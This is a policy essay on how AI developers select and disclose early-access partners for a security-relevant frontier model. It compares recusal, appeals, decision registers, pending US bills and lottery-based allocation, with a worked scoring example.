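Developers could give written reasons when they refuse an applicant early access. An applicant that gets no explanation may conclude that it should have been friendlier to the developer. If it is told that it had no limit on which staff could use the model, it can ask its security team to fix that. Writing reasons takes staff time, and a few would have to stay vague, for instance when an intelligence agency has warned the developer about an applicant's owners.

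Under a recusal rule, someone other than the developer decides whether to accept an applicant that has a financial tie to the developer. This removes the incentive to invest in a developer in the hope of getting early access. The rule would have been a lot of work to apply to Project Glasswing, because six of the eleven launch partners had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and the substitute would have had to learn enough about an unreleased model to judge all six. Now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares, the rule would also need a minimum stake, or it would apply to every bank that holds a few shares.

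An independent appeal gives the final decision to someone other than the developer, so a firm that has annoyed the developer can still contest being denied access. It takes more time than the other requirements and involves showing confidential material to another group of people.

An end date for early access limits partners' lead time, and so the size of the favour a developer could ask for in return. But this again weakens security, so a model with strong hacking abilities would need a review date instead. On that date, the developer would publish its decision to widen access or extend the restriction, with reasons for any extension.

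### Separate bargains with government

Developers might have their own reasons to want common rules, as Louise Marie Hurel argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a RUSI commentary from June 2026, when Fable 5 was offline. She argues that access to frontier models has undergone "securitisation". In security studies, the term means that officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle may settle it outside ordinary politics, with less debate and disclosure than usual.

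Hurel worries most about capture, meaning governments shaping what a developer sells and to whom. Developers have no shared standard for access, so each negotiates its own terms with officials. A company that has just been labelled a supply-chain risk cannot easily refuse a "voluntary" request. Its competitors have a reason to keep quiet and strike their own deals, because a good relationship with the US security agencies brings contracts. Officials can therefore put pressure on one company at a time. Hurel thinks a shared standard would make that pressure easier to resist, though it would not end it, because a developer could point to a rule that its competitors also followed.

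Later events fit her argument fairly well. In September, the White House reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. If every developer had published a rule giving national testing bodies a model four weeks before release, either company could have answered that the request would break an industry-wide commitment, and officials would have had to argue with the whole industry. But a standard is little help against an order with legal force. Anthropic would have had to obey the Commerce Department's June directive whatever it had promised others.

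Hurel wants the standard to define levels of access. She points out that "trusted partner" and "preview access" don't describe what anyone can do with a model, and calls them political labels used in place of technical ones. A technical level would specify, for example, whether the safeguards are on, whether the recipient sees the model's raw reasoning and how long the access lasts. She reports that even some security researchers in the existing vetted programmes do not understand what kind of access they have.

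RUSI has developed an Access-Risk matrix for outside testers, with accompanying security controls. Hurel offers the matrix as an example of a shared vocabulary but does not set out its levels. The idea suits early access in general, because a developer that ties each level of access to a risk and a set of controls has less room to make special arrangements for partners it favors. The developer would still need another way to choose when more applicants meet the controls than it can serve.

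Several principles in Hurel's commentary come from computer security and apply easily to a partner list. "Least privilege" means giving someone no more access than their task requires, so a hospital that only scans its own code shouldn't get a version that will attack live websites. "Need-to-know" would keep the model from staff who do no security work. Access should also be proportionate and end on a set date. Hurel applies the same test to the government's 30-day preview under the June order, asking whether a review of hacking abilities needs all 30 days or whether that is just the period the parties could agree on.

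She accepts that standards bodies work slowly, so she would leave formal standards until later and start with minimum disclosure and published criteria for triggering a review and granting a trusted designation. Parts could stay classified as long as other governments could see and reuse the general scheme.

A common standard also means that interested parties need to capture only one set of rules. Hurel warns that the White House and a few developers could write the standard between themselves, turning today's private bargains into an official rule. She lists the Frontier Model Forum as one possible venue, but it is an industry body, so its members would be setting rules for themselves. Competition law is another difficulty, because if rival developers agreed not to serve certain customers, an excluded firm could call the agreement a boycott. An agreement on what developers must disclose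 would be much safer than one on whom they admit.

### A register of decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a "decision register", the most detailed proposal for recording decisions. The register is meant for decisions to train, release or keep running a powerful AI system. The paper does not discuss how a developer picks early users, but the register would work for that choice with little change.

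The developer makes each entry before it acts. The entry records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. The developer adds the outcome later. An independent supervisor reads the full entry, and the public reads a summary that names the person who made the decision and states whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor keeps challengers' names confidential so that junior staff can object without damaging their careers. If the developer withholds anything from the summary, it has to say why and for how long, and it must always disclose that the entry exists.

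A developer's record of an early-access decision might show that a maker of hospital software scored 71 against a cut-off of 75, that the developer's investment fund owned 3% of a competing firm that was given access, that a member of the security team objected, and that a named vice president overruled the objection. An auditor could read 300 such records and check whether objections were overruled more often for firms with ties to the developer, instead of trying to prove favouritism from press releases.

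Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a record alone gives only "answerability", the duty to explain oneself. It becomes accountability when the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. The same distinction applies to the six requirements, because criteria, lists and reasons make a developer explain its choices, but only recusal, appeal and an end date can change who has the model. A developer that adopted only the first three, which are easier, could look very open without changing the outcome for any refused applicant.

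They also want each public answer to include a number that somebody else can measure, and think the most informative one is how many decisions changed after a challenge. For early access, that would be the number of refusals a developer reversed. If a developer refused 250 applicants and reversed none of those decisions, either it made no mistakes or its appeal procedure is useless, and the entries should show which.

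The proposal has three stages. A developer first publishes its register and a map of who holds which powers, which it can do without anyone's agreement. It then signs a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions. The last stage is a law, because a company can withdraw from a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a developer gives up little by going first, since it reveals how it makes decisions and nothing about what its models can do. This argument is weaker for early access, because the names of a developer's first customers are useful to competitors.

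Nobody appears to have tested the register at an AI developer. Its support comes from fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe as "principles, not proof". Three of the group disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The most likely failure, which the group also describes, is that staff write down the objection after the decision. The entry then shows that someone listened, but not that the objection could have changed anything.

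### Three bills on release, none on recipients

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed two bills and a discussion draft that would regulate frontier models in some detail. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

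| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government standards, which the Commerce Secretary can enforce by blocking a release |
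| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules on which firms get early access | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The bills appear not to cover the last row. Hashim and colleagues describe provisions on whether a developer may release a model and who tests it first, but none on how the developer picks its first customers. The bills would therefore govern early access for safety testers and leave commercial and defensive access to the developer.

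The SAFE AI Act draft requires testing before internal or external deployment. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, looks like external deployment, so the government could have stopped it if the draft had been law. But if the model had passed the tests, Anthropic could still have chosen the same partners, in private, for any reason.

The MONITOR Act requires approval before a developer can release a model, so its effect on early access depends on whether supplying 50 partners counts as a release. If it does, the regulator could perhaps attach conditions on who the partners are. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid licensing by never moving beyond a preview, and the law would encourage the restricted previews that give developers the most leverage.

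The FRONTIER Act may be the easiest to amend. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post about the version introduced in July, reports that developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new model. A clause requiring that report to state how many organisations had early access, what criteria they were chosen by, and how many had financial ties to the developer would meet part of the disclosure requirements with little added burden. The July version also let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model. Without criteria for recipients, the Secretary could use the power to "restrict" to decide who keeps access, as the government's de facto licensing did in June.

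The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give developers a reason to vet recipients carefully, but no reason to treat refused applicants fairly. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, whereas only nine weeks passed between Mythos Preview and a public model of the same class. Since none of the proposals would override stronger state laws, a state could require disclosure of recipients sooner.

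### Who should choose

*Final Authority in AI Governance* would let developers decide whether to release a model and who may use its most dangerous functions, because they have the knowledge to decide and can act quickly. It also warns of "authority without consequence", in which a developer controls a decision whose results fall on others. It adds that industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40, so outsiders know less about the companies that hold this authority.

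Choosing early-access partners involves both setting a security standard and ranking the candidates who meet it. A developer is well placed to judge that a model is too dangerous to give to anyone without strong security. But it has no special insight into which of two equally secure hospitals should go first, and if the hospital it turns down is attacked, the patients suffer most of the harm. The paper's argument therefore supports letting developers set the standard, but it is a much weaker reason to let them do the ranking.

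A government agency acting under a statute would answer to courts and to Congress. It could put public safety ahead of sales, but it could also reward the governing party's friends, and it might be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of speed in its comments on a proposal for mandatory government tests before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release its model anyway, so the rule would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to test on time. An agency that chose early-access recipients would have a similar problem, because a backlog would either admit unchecked organisations, if unanswered applications were approved by default, or keep out the defenders the scheme was meant to help.

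In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with stricter conditions for more capable and autonomous systems. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need would get access to frontier systems, and providers would log their use. Toh and Jain consider developers fast at assigning tiers but unverified, and regulators authoritative but "slow and coarse". They recommend an independent evaluation body that publishes the criteria and the evidence each tier requires, much as an engineering body publishes the Internet's technical standards.

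Their scheme sets out who is eligible, but not how to choose among eligible applicants when there are too few places. An independent panel could also make that choice, but its independence would need protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest paying supervisors from a fund that all developers pay into, and asking who can dismiss them. The panel would still rely on the developer for information about the model.

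A lottery removes applicants' reason to court the developer, but it ignores how much good each applicant could do. A queue is easier to abuse than a lottery, since a developer can tell a friend in advance when applications will open.

### Three hundred applicants for fifty places

Suppose that 300 organisations have passed a developer's security checks and want access to a model that finds software flaws. The developer has enough computing for 50 of them during a three-month preview. An assessor has scored how much the public would gain from each:

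- 35 makers of very widely used software, worth 10 points each
- 40 suppliers to hospitals and utilities, worth 4 points each
- 225 smaller organisations, worth 1 point each

The developer has financial ties to ten of the 40 suppliers. The best possible choice takes all 35 software makers and any 15 suppliers, for a total of 35 × 10 + 15 × 4 = 410 points. In a lottery among all 300, each applicant has a one in six chance, and the expected total is

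$$\frac{50}{300}\,(35 \times 10 + 40 \times 4 + 225 \times 1) = \frac{735}{6} \approx 123 \text{ points.}$$

A plain lottery would admit only about six of the 35 organisations whose patches protect nearly everyone, and would lose about 70% of the benefit.

| Chooser | Who gets the 50 places | What it would disclose | What a refused applicant could challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under published rules | The 35 software makers and the 15 suppliers it prefers | Criteria, recipients and financial ties | Whether the developer followed its rules, if it has agreed to outside review |
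| Agency under statute | The 35 and 15 suppliers chosen on grounds set by law | Criteria and written reasons, apart from classified parts | The decision, in court |
| Independent panel | The 35 and 15 suppliers chosen by vote | Scores, votes and members' interests | Its score, before members who took no part |
| Lottery | Any 50 | Entry rules and the method of the draw | Exclusion from the draw, or the way it was run |

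The developer, the agency and the panel would all admit the 35 software makers. Their power comes from choosing who fills the last 15 places, for which 40 suppliers have the same score and each has a reason to please whoever decides. A developer could admit all ten suppliers it has ties to without breaking any published rule.

Drawing lots for only those 15 places would remove that opportunity and keep the total expected benefit at 410 points. Each supplier would have a 15 in 40 (37.5%) chance, and on average just under four of the ten with ties would get in. An auditor could also compare a developer's own choices with the results expected from a fair draw. If a developer picked the 15 by hand and seven or more had ties, the auditor would know that a fair draw produces such a result only about 2% of the time.

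The public could check the draw without seeing any names. The developer would give each applicant a number and announce in advance that it will derive the winning numbers from a later public event, such as a state lottery result. Each applicant could then confirm its own result.

Favouritism could still enter through the scores. A developer that wanted to admit a particular supplier could score it at 10 instead of 4, and the supplier would get in without facing the draw. Recusal and appeal therefore matter most in the scoring, no matter who runs the draw.

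Scoring also takes time. An agency with ten reviewers, each scoring one application per working day, would need six weeks to score the 300 applications and would finish nearly halfway through the preview. It could avoid the delay by scoring organisations once a year, before anyone knew which model they would get. Applicants could then also correct mistakes before the scores were used.

### Target lists, slow appeals and compliance costs

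The objection that publishing a list of recipients gives attackers a list of targets has some force, although the best-known members of Project Glasswing were publicly known anyway. Full secrecy mainly protects the lesser-known members, which may also be the easiest to break into.

A developer could publish figures about its early-access partners immediately and their names later. Disclosing, for example, that twelve of fifty recipients have invested in the developer and nine are outside the United States would not help anyone steal access to the model. An auditor would see the names immediately. The public would see them once an equivalent model was on open sale, because an attacker would then gain little by stealing access. If that never happened, the names might have to stay secret for years, and the auditor's report would be the only check. The developer would still have to follow the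 register's rule and state a reason and a period for anything it withheld, so the secrecy would at least not continue by default.

Appeals can be quick enough if the developer plans for them. Suppose that one in ten of the 250 refused applicants appeals, and that one appeal in five succeeds. That makes five successes. The developer could hold back five of the 50 places for two weeks while a reviewer decides the 25 cases. The successful applicants would still have about eleven of the thirteen weeks, and the empty places would waste only

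$$\frac{5 \times 2}{50 \times 13} \approx 1.5\%$$

of the total access time. In a 13-day preview like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, the same appeal would end after the public release. All it could offer is a finding that the refusal was wrong and perhaps a place in the next preview. For most firms, missing 13 days does little harm, but a developer could use a series of short previews to favour the same partners each time. A reviewer should therefore be able to look at the pattern across several releases.

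The objection about compliance costs is the hardest of these to answer, because the costs affect both developers and applicants. If keeping a register and paying reviewers costs $500,000 a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while one with $5 million spends 10%. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that shared services and lighter rules for less capable systems would reduce this gap but not eliminate it.

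The best remedy is to exempt developers whose models are no better than what anyone can buy, because those developers have little leverage. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took a similar approach to safety duties. The July version covered only developers with substantial spending on AI research, so that smaller companies could avoid the paperwork, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A spending threshold is simple to apply, but a large capability gap would be a better trigger for early-access rules.

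Even if the application forms are short, criteria based on how many people use a product favour large firms. A developer could reserve some places for smaller organisations. In the example, giving ten of the 15 suppliers' places to small organisations would lower the total from 410 points to 380, or about 7%.
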